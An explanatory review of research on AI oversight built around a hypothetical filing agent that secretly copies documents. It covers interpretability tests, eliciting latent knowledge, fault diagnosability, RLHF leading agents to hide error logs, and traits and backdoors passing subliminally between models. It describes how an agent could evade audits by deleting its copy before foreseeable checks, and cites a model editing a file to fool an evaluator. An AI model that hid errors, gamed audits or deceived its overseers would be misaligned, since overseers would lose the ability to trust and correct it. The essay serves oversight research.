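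An overseer who suspects where a rare harm occurs can make it much easier to find by testing there more often. Asiaee applies this to interventions, but the same arithmetic works for inputs. Suppose the filing agent copies a tenth of the documents marked "secret" and no others, and these make up 1 per cent of the total, so that it again copies one input in 1,000. If the overseer draws half of the tests from documents marked "secret", 58 tests are enough for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the agent copy one, compared with about 3,000 without the suspicion. If the overseer suspects the wrong mark and draws half of the tests from documents the agent never copies, the number rises to about 6,000.

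Once the weights are applied, the certified average still estimates the agent's behaviour on ordinary inputs, so the explanation "no copy is ever sent" remains 99.9 per cent accurate. An overseer who has found a copy should focus on that case rather than the average. Asiaee accepts that the method can't show whether the chosen score measures the right thing.

### Testing the tests

In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested more than thirty scores for judging explanations on ten simulated systems, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, and an old computer processor. Each system had an accepted explanation and versions of it that they had deliberately broken. Scores that only compared outputs under normal conditions could not reliably distinguish the accepted explanation from the broken ones, and only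 scores based on interventions did well.

Six further experiments each contained a subtle error that was hard or impossible to detect by observation alone, and IIA detected only two of the six. Méloux and colleagues propose the causal abstraction error, which compares intermediate variables as well as outputs and also disturbs the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. This measure detected all six errors, but without the disturbances it missed two, including one in which a variable left out of the explanation influenced the result. This supports intervening on the neurons that an explanation of the filing agent leaves out.

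For most of the systems, about 30 interventions detected a broken explanation almost every time, but these explanations failed often. In another experiment, the false explanation was wrong only when the first item in a list was the smallest, which happens less often in longer lists. The number of tests needed grew in proportion to the length of the list, regardless of network size. Thirty random tests would have only a 3 per cent chance of detecting a copy that the agent sends on one input in 1,000. Méloux and colleagues also warn that a sufficiently contrived map could still pass.

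Their score is an average over interventions. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) uses the largest error instead, so a large error isn't averaged away by small ones. Its models have a finite number of variables and values, so it can check every case in a chosen set of interventions. For a large language model, the largest error in a sample shows only that the true worst case is at least that bad.

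An explanation can also get a better worst-case score by leaving things out. In one example, a laboratory simplifies a model of smoking, tar and lung cancer. A version that keeps smoking and a general measure of health has a worst-case error of about 0.385, while one that merges everything into a single state has an error of zero, as any such abstraction does. Zennaro and colleagues therefore also measure how much information is lost when someone uses the simple model to reconstruct results in the detailed one.

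## Whether harmful and harmless mechanisms that look alike can be told apart

More tests and better scores help only if a harmful agent leaves a different record from a harmless one. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, describes an imagined case in which the records are the same. A vault contains a diamond, a camera and many machines for stopping thieves. The machines are too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI operates them. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show if a given plan is carried out. Another part looks for plans whose predicted video would please the owner.

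Suppose an AI predicts what a vault's camera will show under different plans for protecting a diamond. Under some plans the diamond stays in the vault, and under others a thief takes it and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera. The video is the same in both cases, so the owner's observations put both outcomes in one class. But the AI can hardly predict a perfect video of a missing diamond without representing the picture somewhere, so the distinction the owner needs should already be inside the AI. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge".

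### Two reporters with the same training record

The obvious approach is to train a reporter, an extra network that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People supply the right answers in simple cases, where they are sure what happened, and hope the reporter will also be right in complicated ones.

Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. The "direct translator" converts what the predictor has worked out into an answer. The "human simulator" answers with what a person who saw the video and the plan would believe. The two agree whenever the person is right, so they agree on all the training cases. They disagree about the picture, where the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". If the people labelling the training cases make even one mistake, training favours the human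 simulator, because it makes the same mistake.

The owner could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it, since a clever enough plan might fool all the cameras. They also dislike having to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from the AI that guards it.

The Alignment Research Center later held a contest for better ideas. One proposal in its *ELK prize results* takes two worlds with identical videos, one where the diamond is safe and one where it has been stolen, and rewards reporters whose answers differ between them. The human simulator would not earn the reward, because it has to give the same answers in both worlds. But a reporter could also earn it by basing its answers on some other difference, such as the temperature in the vault.

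### Different reasons for the same result

Paul Christiano, who founded the Center, has also asked more generally whether there is always an efficient way to tell which of two sufficiently different mechanisms was at work when both can produce the same result.

Number theory provides a hard case. To test whether a number n is prime, we can pick another number a and check whether n divides aⁿ − a. A prime passes for every a. So does 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, but only because subtracting one from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560. The factors of 561 are easy to find, but factoring very large numbers takes far too long, and a person who knew only this test could not distinguish the two reasons for passing. Mathematicians have better tests, but knowing the first one helps little in finding them. Cryptographers have constructed even harder cases, in which, under standard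 assumptions, no efficient observer can detect the difference.

The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* sketches a method for less hopeless cases. The game of life is a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules, and a glider is a pattern of five live cells that travels diagonally. In the paper's example, scientists can see only two cells, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each is on 0.1 per cent of the time. If they were independent, A would be on and B would be on exactly 100 steps later 0.0001 per cent of the time, but this actually happens 0.01 per cent of the time.

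The scientists train a model to predict the readings, then try to find out why it produces this pattern so often. An argument that treats all cells as independent predicts no excess. If they add that the five cells of a glider sometimes appear and meet nothing on their way, the predicted rate rises to about 0.004 per cent, which is the right order of magnitude. The next time the pattern occurs, they check whether, inside the model, the five cells appeared and met nothing on their way. If not, something other than a glider caused the pattern.

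In the vault, the video usually looks good because the diamond is there and the camera is working. A picture of the diamond placed in front of the camera produces the same video for a different reason, so the method should flag it even if nobody has thought of that trick. This makes the method very attractive to an overseer, since most of the approaches so far required someone to think of the harm first.

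Suppose 0.01 per cent of the patterns in the training data had some other cause. A complete explanation of the data would include that cause, and so would also cover new cases with that cause. The Center therefore proposes flagging a new case if any explanation covers, say, 99.9 per cent of the pattern in training but does not cover that case. But this can flag harmless oddities, such as a real glider that formed in an unusual way. It might even flag every new case, because each has some property that was rare in training, and an explanation can exclude cases with that property. The Center hopes to rule out such explanations by their structure, but says it doesn't know whether this will work.

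Finding the explanation in the first place is also hard. The Alignment Research Center offers the networks in *AlgZoo*, which have 8 to 1,408 parameters, as challenging tests for anyone trying to explain networks completely, while large language models have many billions of parameters.

### When a fault has to show itself

Control engineers have a precise condition for whether an observer can detect a hidden fault. They model a machine as a system that moves between states through events, some of which the observer can see. A fault is an event the observer cannot see. The system is diagnosable if, after any fault, the observer will be certain that it happened within a bounded number of further events. Equivalently, for a system with finitely many states, no faulty run can look like a faultless run forever.

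Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis (1998), in *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems*, describe how to check this, using results they published in 1995. They build a second machine, the diagnoser, which keeps a list of all the states the system could be in, given what the observer has seen, and marks the ones that come after a fault. To apply this to the filing agent, suppose that it starts in W0 and may secretly make a copy while it is working, which takes it to W1. Making the copy is the fault. The diagnoser starts in the first row:

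| What the overseer has just seen | Possible states | Is there a copy? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working | W0 or W1 | Uncertain |
| "Next", then filed | F0 or F1 | Uncertain |
| An audit of a filed document, no alarm | F0 | No |
| An audit of a filed document, alarm | L | Yes |

If nobody audits, the diagnoser alternates between the first two rows forever. Waiting longer rules out neither possibility, because an agent without a copy can alternate between W0 and F0 indefinitely, and an agent with one can do the same between W1 and F1. Sampath and colleagues call this kind of diagnoser loop an indeterminate cycle, and a system is diagnosable if and only if its diagnoser has none.

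The filing agent therefore fails the test if audits are optional, because in one possible run nobody ever audits. It passes if the overseer must audit the document every tenth time the agent files it. In the worst case, the agent makes its copy just after taking out a document that has passed an audit, and the alarm goes off 20 actions later, after nineteen "next"s and an audit. The timing of audits also matters, as it did for Nixon's controllers with limited memory, because an audit of a working agent reveals nothing.

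Forced audits are an example of what Sampath and colleagues call active diagnosis, in which engineers design the controller so that faults can be detected. They illustrate this with a pump and a valve, and note that two controllers can meet the same design objectives even though only one makes faults detectable. Their procedure finds, in a finite number of rounds, the largest part of the behaviour engineers are willing to allow that is both diagnosable and enforceable by the controller. Engineers can't do this by approving one kind of behaviour at a time, because two sets of runs may each be diagnosable when their combination is not.

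The condition ignores probability. If an audit detects a copy only half the time, the agent fails the test because an endless series of missed detections is possible, even though the chance that ten audits all miss the copy is less than one in a thousand. A more serious limitation is that applying the condition requires a complete model of the system, including its faulty states, which engineers have for a pump but nobody has for a language model.

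### Predicting an agent from its past behaviour

Without such a model, an overseer who wants to predict what the agent will do in a new environment may have only a record of its past behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much an observer can infer from such a record. Their assumptions favour the observer. The agent always chooses the action it expects to score highest, its expectations are correct in the environment where it trained, and the observer has unlimited data from that environment, including the scores. They call the agent weakly predictable in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one action.

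In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure has two levels, and 40 per cent of patients are naturally at level 1. The AI will now treat patients whose other medicine keeps them all at level 1. The old data show how the 40 per cent respond at that level. They do not show how the other 60 per cent would respond, so the AI might expect all of them to recover, or none:

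| Treatment | Patients at level 1 who recovered, as a share of all patients | Recovery the AI might expect with everyone at level 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40% | 40% to 100% |
| B | 20% | 20% to 80% |

The ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The AI may believe that A is up to 40 percentage points worse than B, or up to 80 points better. When the AI has no further information about each patient, the theorem of Bellot and colleagues reduces to a short condition. The observer can rule out B if and only if

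P(level 1 and recovery, under A) + P(level 1 and no recovery, under B) > 1

Here the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. It can exceed 1 only if level 1 occurred in more than half of the old data, averaged over the two treatments. By the same arithmetic, an overseer who has mostly watched an agent under audit cannot rule out any action by that agent when it is not audited.

If the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, but not how, the observer can't rule anything out, whatever the data. The observer also does worse if the AI's goal differs slightly from the one its designers measured. If at least 90 per cent of the patients who recover by the designers' measure also recover by the AI's, the AI may believe that A is up to 64 points worse than B, instead of 40. If nobody knows how the two measures are related, there is no useful limit on that difference.

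Bellot and colleagues also ask whether an observer can tell if an agent means to be fair, meaning that it would expect the same result for a person if that person belonged to a different group. If results are scored from 0 to 1, an observer can only place the difference the agent expects within a range of width 1 that includes zero, so no record of behaviour, however long, can show that the agent intends to be unfair or that it is close to fair. Observing the agent in several environments does narrow the limits an observer can place on its choice of action, so an overseer who can run experiments is better off than one who only watches.

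According to *General agents contain world models* (2025), an agent that does well at a wide enough range of long tasks must have an accurate model of its environment encoded in its policy. This gives some reason to expect that the missing information is inside the agent. But the proof covers only environments that the agent can observe completely, and it does not show what the agent uses the model for.

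### Classifiers that always agree

Samuel Marks, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a simpler problem for people who study the internals of models. In *Discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers*, two classifiers give the same answer on every available input, but only one reaches its answers in the intended way. The task is to work out which one. The two will disagree on inputs that nobody has labelled, and in the hard version the researcher may not see those inputs.

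Marks and colleagues had already solved an easy case in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), with a method called SHIFT. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using a small language model, Pythia-70M. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier could get every answer right by recognising gender, and this one relied mostly on gender.

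To find out what it was using, they applied sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often guess what a feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. The researchers found the 67 features with the most influence on the classifier's answers, judged that 55 of them had nothing to do with the job, and set those to zero. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

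| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Profession, worst of the four groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Without the 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Without them, then retrained on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT did almost as well as training on the balanced data, without using any of it. When the researchers used the balanced data to choose which 55 features to remove, accuracy on profession was no higher than when they used their own judgement. They tried SHIFT on single neurons but gave up because they could interpret hardly any of them. A person using SHIFT only needs to recognise an irrelevant feature on seeing it, without having suspected gender in advance.

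Later work showed that this test was too easy. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports that removing only the 10 features closest to the input, which mostly respond to particular words, gives an accuracy of 85.6 per cent. Removing the other 45 gives 84 per cent. Deleting words such as "she" and "Mr" from the biographies and training a new classifier gives 93.7 per cent without sparse autoencoders. The critics blame the dataset more than the method, though deleting the words requires someone to suspect beforehand that the classifier relies on gender.

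*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) found that SHIFT also improved a biased classifier built on Gemma-2-2B, a much larger model, with a language model judging the features. But researchers have been slow to move beyond the original task. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) again compares methods, including SHIFT, on removing gender from the same biographies.

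Marks doubts that SHIFT would solve the problem of the diamond. Suppose one classifier labels statements by whether they are true and another by whether clever people think they are true. The second may have a feature for "true according to clever people". Researchers interpret features by looking at what activates them, and in every case they can check, this feature is active for the same statements as a feature for "true". They would therefore be unable to distinguish the two features, just as they were unable to distinguish the classifiers.

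Marks is more hopeful about telling mechanisms apart in cases of sensor tampering, because a classifier that accounts for tampering should depend on information about cameras that an honest one doesn't need. Marks also suggests interpreting a feature by its role among other features instead of by its inputs alone. For the filing agent, a feature that is active whenever a document is marked "secret" could belong to a mechanism for protecting the document or to one for copying it. The feature's effects later in the network might show which.

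### Evidence that convinces other people

Even if an overseer found a feature that seemed to stand for keeping a secret copy, the company that sells the agent could reply that the overseer had misread it. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence has to "bottom out behaviorally", at least in part, if it is to convince people who did not collect it. Internal evidence can still contribute. If a tool reveals malicious reasoning inside a model, and the malicious parts also predict what the model does, others have a reason to trust the tool. Without that support, a tool that puts internal activity into words may, like the reporter in the vault, produce only what a person would expect to read.

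This standard is sensible for accusing a model but poor for clearing it. Code plainly meant to open a security hole is good evidence against the model that wrote it, even if another safeguard makes the hole harmless. Good behaviour is much weaker evidence in a model's favour, because a scheming model (one that hides its real aims until it can act on them) would also behave well in a test it recognised. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* gives this as a reason to doubt that behavioural tests can show that a model is not scheming. A company that relies on such tests may release a scheming model or hold back a harmless one.

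Together, the two arguments leave a gap. In the filing agent's case, an alarm would convince everybody, but if the agent never triggers one, the only evidence of a copy may be internal, the kind other people are least likely to accept.

### When the model makes the finer distinction

So far the overseer has been trying to separate two things that look the same from outside, but an overseer can also group together two things that a model may distinguish. For example, an overseer who treats a test as a sample of real use puts the two in one class, but a model that can tell them apart may behave differently in each.

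Suppose a company runs the same hacking test on two versions of a model, with instructions that describe the target as a real software project. The older version often submits malicious code to the project. The newer one does so less often, but it also states more often that it is in a test. It may have become better behaved or better at recognising tests, and either change would lower the rate of attacks. Insisting to the model that the target is real would not show which change occurred, because the model may treat that statement as part of the test.

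An agent that recognises a test could also defeat the forced audits. Suppose the filing agent knows that every tenth filing brings an audit, so it deletes its copy just before and makes a new one afterwards. Every audit then finds F0, and the agent can keep a copy nine-tenths of the time while having the same audit record as an agent that never kept one. Surprise audits partly solve this. If each filing has a one in ten chance of an audit that the agent can't foresee, an agent that always keeps a copy has less than a 5 per cent chance of getting through 29 filings undetected. But this works only if the agent can't recognise an audit in time to delete the copy.

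## Whether training moves harmful behaviour to where the overseer cannot see it

A filing agent that deletes its copy before every audit may not have planned to do so, because training can produce the same behaviour by trial and error if people reward an agent for what they see. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips they preferred. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a 2017 case in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched a video and sometimes thought the hand was grasping the ball when the hand was only in front of it, so their positive feedback reinforced the wrong behaviour.

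When nobody is training the hand, a blind spot like this only leads to some wrong verdicts. But once the verdicts are used as the reward, a real grasp and a fake one are rewarded equally, and the fake is probably easier to learn.

Suppose one filing agent in a thousand keeps a secret copy, and working from the copy lets it file 11 documents in the time the others take to file 10. Without training, the share of agents with a copy stays at one in a thousand. Suppose instead that each round of training makes every kind of agent more common in proportion to the number of documents it files. The odds that an agent keeps a copy then grow by 10 per cent per round. After 73 rounds more than half of the agents keep one, and after 145 rounds 99.9 per cent do, but the overseer sees only that filing has become faster.

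If the copy had no effect on filing, this training would not change how common it is, and if it slowed the agent down, training would remove it. This kind of selection makes a hidden harm more common only if the harm improves something the overseer can see.

### Rewarding what the person believes happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turn the robot hand's problem into a mathematical model of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for this kind of training. A history h is everything that happened in one run, and G(h) is how good it really was by the person's own standards. The person sees only an observation O(h), such as a log file, and forms a belief about which histories could have produced it. The apparent score of the history is then

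G_obs(h) = average of G over the histories the person thinks may lie behind O(h)

When the person compares two runs, they are more likely to prefer the one with the higher apparent score, G_obs. With enough comparisons, RLHF learns G_obs up to a constant and trains the agent to maximise it. Every history in the same observational class has the same G_obs.

The person overestimates a history by G_obs − G if that is positive, and underestimates it by G − G_obs if that is positive. Lang and colleagues use the averages of these two errors to define two ways in which a policy can go wrong, compared with the policy that is really best:

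- Deceptive inflation: the person overestimates it more, and it looks better.
- Overjustification: the person underestimates it less, but it is really worse.

Overjustification is the less familiar failure. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

Their theorem compares a policy that has the highest real score but not the highest apparent score with a policy for which the reverse is true. If the history fully determines the observation, the second policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. A policy's apparent score minus its real score equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. This difference is larger for the second policy, because its apparent score is higher and its real score is lower, so it must have more overestimation,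 less underestimation or both.

### Hiding an error message

In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics drivers, worth 1 point, and may then try to install CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips. Success is worth another 10 points and failure loses 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and a failure hidden in this way loses 6. A log that mentions only the drivers could mean that the agent stopped there or that it hid a failure. If the person thinks these equally likely, the scores are:

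| What happens after the drivers | What the log shows | Real score | Apparent score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent stops | Drivers | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA fails, error hidden | Drivers | −5 | −2 |
| CUDA fails, error logged | Drivers, then an error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA succeeds | Drivers and CUDA | 11 | 11 |

The average score of each plan depends on how often CUDA installs successfully and how suspicious the person is:

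| Plan | Real score, 50% success | Apparent score, 50% suspicion | Real score, 10% success | Apparent score, 90% suspicion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

If trying CUDA is as likely to succeed as to fail, the best plan is to try it and log any errors. But hiding the errors looks better to the person, because a failed attempt then leaves the same log as no attempt. This is deceptive inflation, because the person then overestimates the agent's performance by 1.5 points on average. Hiding errors would no longer look better if the person thought there was more than a five-in-six chance that such a log concealed a failure.

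If installing CUDA has a 10 per cent chance of success, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But the person is so suspicious that stopping looks like a hidden failure, so to show that it is hiding nothing, the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail, a behaviour called overjustification. When the chance of success is above zero but below a third, no level of suspicion makes RLHF choose the right plan, because trying CUDA with errors hidden always looks better to the person than stopping.

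Lang and colleagues ran both cases with a simulated person, and training produced the policies that the theory predicts. The theorem applies far beyond this example, but it doesn't predict how often the policy that looks best differs from the one that is best. It assumes unlimited comparisons, perfect training and a person who doesn't learn from experience. In the first case, the person keeps thinking that half of these logs are innocent, although the trained agent never stops early. If the person knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, the apparent and real averages would be equal.

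There is also some evidence from language models, so the problem is not confined to toy examples. Lang and Forré cite a 2024 experiment in which a model secretly edited a file to make a simulated evaluator believe the model had completed a checklist. In another, models misled people with limited time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and programs. In both experiments, though, the evaluators had a large blind spot.

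### Values that the feedback cannot reveal

RLHF goes wrong in the CUDA example partly because it assumes the person is judging what really happened. If we knew what the person believed had happened, we could correct for any mistake in that belief. For example, if evaluators reward a hand that is only in front of a ball, and we know they think it is grasping the ball, we learn that they like grasping.

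Lang and colleagues prove how far this correction can go. The feedback reveals only the average of G over what the person believes, for each possible observation. A different scoring rule G̃ produces exactly the same choices if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ comes from some reward for individual states and averages to zero under the person's belief for every observation. They call the set of all such G′ the ambiguity. No amount of feedback can reduce it.

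A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors. If the person reading the log thinks the two cases are equally likely, adding 100 points to the reward for success with suppression and subtracting 100 from the reward for success without it doesn't change the average reward they expect from any log. A reward-learning algorithm given the person's exact beliefs may therefore still settle on this altered reward, and train the agent to suppress errors.

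Correcting for the person's beliefs produced the best policy in three of four test cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck, because the theory still allowed a wrong answer. In the fourth case, with even odds and 50 per cent suspicion, the agent went on hiding errors.

The filing agent is a worse case. If the overseer sees only labels and always thinks there is a 50% chance of a secret copy, we can add 100 points to both states with a copy and subtract 100 from both states without one. These changes cancel out in the overseer's expected score, so their feedback would be the same however much they hate secret copies.

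### Modelling the overseer's beliefs

Lang and Forré assume that people think about a computer's history in terms of features, such as "the code is simple" or "the code has a security hole", because nobody forms a belief about every possible history. A history's real score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the person values it. The person's feedback is the same sum, calculated from the features they believe are present.

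The ambiguity disappears if the real features of every possible history are a weighted sum of the features the person perceived in the cases they judged. If we know nothing else about the person's values, this condition is also necessary.

In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a person rates four blocks of code and misses a security hole in one of them. The other three have no holes. Because the person sees no hole in any block, the ratings fit a scoring rule that rewards holes as well as one that punishes them. Lang and Forré then add a fifth block with the same features as the faulty one, but this time the person notices the hole. Suppose the person rates this block −9 and rated the first faulty block 1. A hole must then be worth −10 to them, so the feedback determines that the first faulty block should also score −9, even though the person still hasn't noticed its hole.

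An overseer of the filing agent could apply the same method by judging one case in which an audit has exposed a copy. But the correction works only if the learner can identify which other agents have a copy and which of those the overseer wrongly thinks have none. Getting an AI to report which agents have a copy is the diamond-in-the-vault problem.

Lang and Forré allow the model of the person to be broader than the true one, as long as it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one can and has zero ambiguity itself. A broader model never has less ambiguity than the true one and may have more. They suggest building a broader model from the internal features of a large AI model, which might include most of the concepts people use, but they report no experiments on this.

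### Good reasons to withhold information

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024; ICML 2025) shows that an agent caught suppressing part of a log doesn't necessarily have harmful aims. The assistant in the paper wants exactly what the person wants, though it may not know what that is. It counts as interfering with the person's observations if it could have taken another action with the same effects and reward that would have told the person more.

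A good assistant often has no reason to hide its errors. Suppose a person gains 1 point by running an experiment if CUDA is present and loses 2 if it isn't, and installing CUDA succeeds half the time. Without a log, the person should not run the experiment, and scores 0. With a log, they can run it only when installation has succeeded, for an average of 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, unlike the agent trained by RLHF, which hid its errors.

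Emmons and colleagues find three exceptions:

| Situation | What the assistant does | Why it helps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person is choosing from a list of CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which are compatible | Removes the incompatible ones | The person picks one that works |
| The person is choosing between two computers without graphics chips, and the assistant will later have to choose for them | Makes one look as if it has graphics chips | The choice reveals what the person prefers |
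| The person needs to know which of two settings is better, and makes mistakes | Shows a short summary instead of the full manual | The person makes a better choice on average |

In the third case, the better setting is worth either 1 or 7 points, with equal probability, and the worse setting is worth nothing. The manual gives the exact value, while the summary only identifies the better setting, so readers of the summary expect that setting to be worth 4 points. If people choose correctly with probability 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is the difference they expect, they average 3.86 points with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. Readers of the manual do worse when the difference is only 1 point, because they then take less care.

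The first exception doesn't count as interference if we consider the assistant's whole policy, because a person who knows that it always removes incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is at least one optimal pair of policies, one for the assistant and one for the person, in which the assistant never interferes at the level of its whole policy. The second exception is harder to defend because the assistant shows the person something false. It would not need to if the person could state their preference, but asking before every decision takes time.

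These examples assume that the assistant shares the person's goals, but an overseer is trying to find out whether it does. They show that suppressing information is weak evidence of bad intent, but they don't show that it is harmless. An overseer could learn more by asking for the full list and checking whether the missing versions were incompatible.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

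People can overlook something in an agent's training data as well as in its behaviour. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one language model picks up another's trait from data that seem unrelated to the trait.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, for example, and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers in the requested format. They then train a "student", another copy of the original model, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl.

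The size of the effect depends heavily on how training can change the student's weights. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favoured cats. The student named the cat 3 per cent of the time when training could change all the weights freely, and 87 per cent of the time when it could change each block of weights in only one direction (a "rank-1 adapter").

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why this happens, which Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise. If teacher and student start with the same weights, then under suitable conditions, learning to imitate the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's change. For small steps and a squared-error measure of imitation, we can see this in one line. Let Δ be the change that gave the teacher its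 trait, and let J describe how the outputs on the number task respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs have shifted by JΔ, so the student's step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. Its overlap with the teacher's change is then

Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

so the step never points away from the teacher, whatever the task.

A made-up model with two weights, a and b, shows why the starting point matters. Its preference for owls is a, and its output on number tasks is a + b. Raising the teacher's a by 1 raises its number output by 1. A student that matches this increase by changing both weights equally raises each by 0.5, so its preference for owls rises by 0.5. If a student's number output is instead b − a, it matches the increase by lowering a by 0.5 and raising b by 0.5, so its preference for owls falls by 0.5.

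Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting weights. Tang and colleagues did find some, but it was much weaker. They compared students with controls trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait, mostly using Pythia models with 160 million parameters:

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
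| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different design (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The medians exclude runs that did not beat the controls, so the typical effect between different models is even smaller. A shared starting point is therefore not necessary, but nearly all the large effects depend on it.

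### How fragile the effect is

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is an artifact of one training method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which produces adapters like the one above. In their tests, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when training could change every weight. Feng and colleagues dispute this. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the effect was strongest at rank 1 and weakened steadily as rank increased. They also found it without adapters when they used far more data. They suggest that restricting the student favours simple solutions, and that "love cats" may be a simpler way to reproduce the numbers than memorising them. But they report each set-up at the learning rate that gave the strongest effect, so their figures show how strong the effect can be more than how strong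 it usually is.

Nief and colleagues also found that the trait depends on context. They trained a student to prefer wolves with the model's standard opening instruction in place. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when tested with the same instruction, but in only 12.9 per cent without it, close to the original model's 8.9 per cent. This makes the effect less robust but also harder to detect, since an overseer who tests with a different instruction could miss it. Detection also depends on the question. Feng and colleagues report that many students answer "Qwen", the name of the model, when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but still include their teacher's animal in stories.

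The lists look alike to a reader, but counting may reveal differences between them. Tang and colleagues recorded how often the teacher's lists began with each number and built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. In the Pythia models, these lists still passed on 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect, which means that much of the signal was in simple frequencies that anyone could have measured. In OLMo models the share was only 5 to 36 per cent. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers within each answer destroyed the signal in earlier experiments, which suggests that order matters more in some models than in others.

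A love of owls is harmless, but other traits can pass on in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student trained on a teacher's answers to ordinary instructions became 16.8 percentage points better at counting letters in words, a skill the teacher had already learned. The paper also reports that backdoors, behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger, were transferred. So if a company's filing agent that keeps copies wrote the training data for its successor, an overseer might read every line and find nothing wrong.

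The company could start the successor from a different model, which would probably weaken the effect. The overseer could also examine the successor's weights instead of the data. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, found that a preference a student model learns from numbers can also affect the pictures made by an image generator that uses the student to interpret text. Their "weight lens" identified nearly every student's trait from its weights alone, including traits that never appeared in the pictures. The lens may not work as well on a habit of keeping secret copies, which is a very different trait from a favourite animal.
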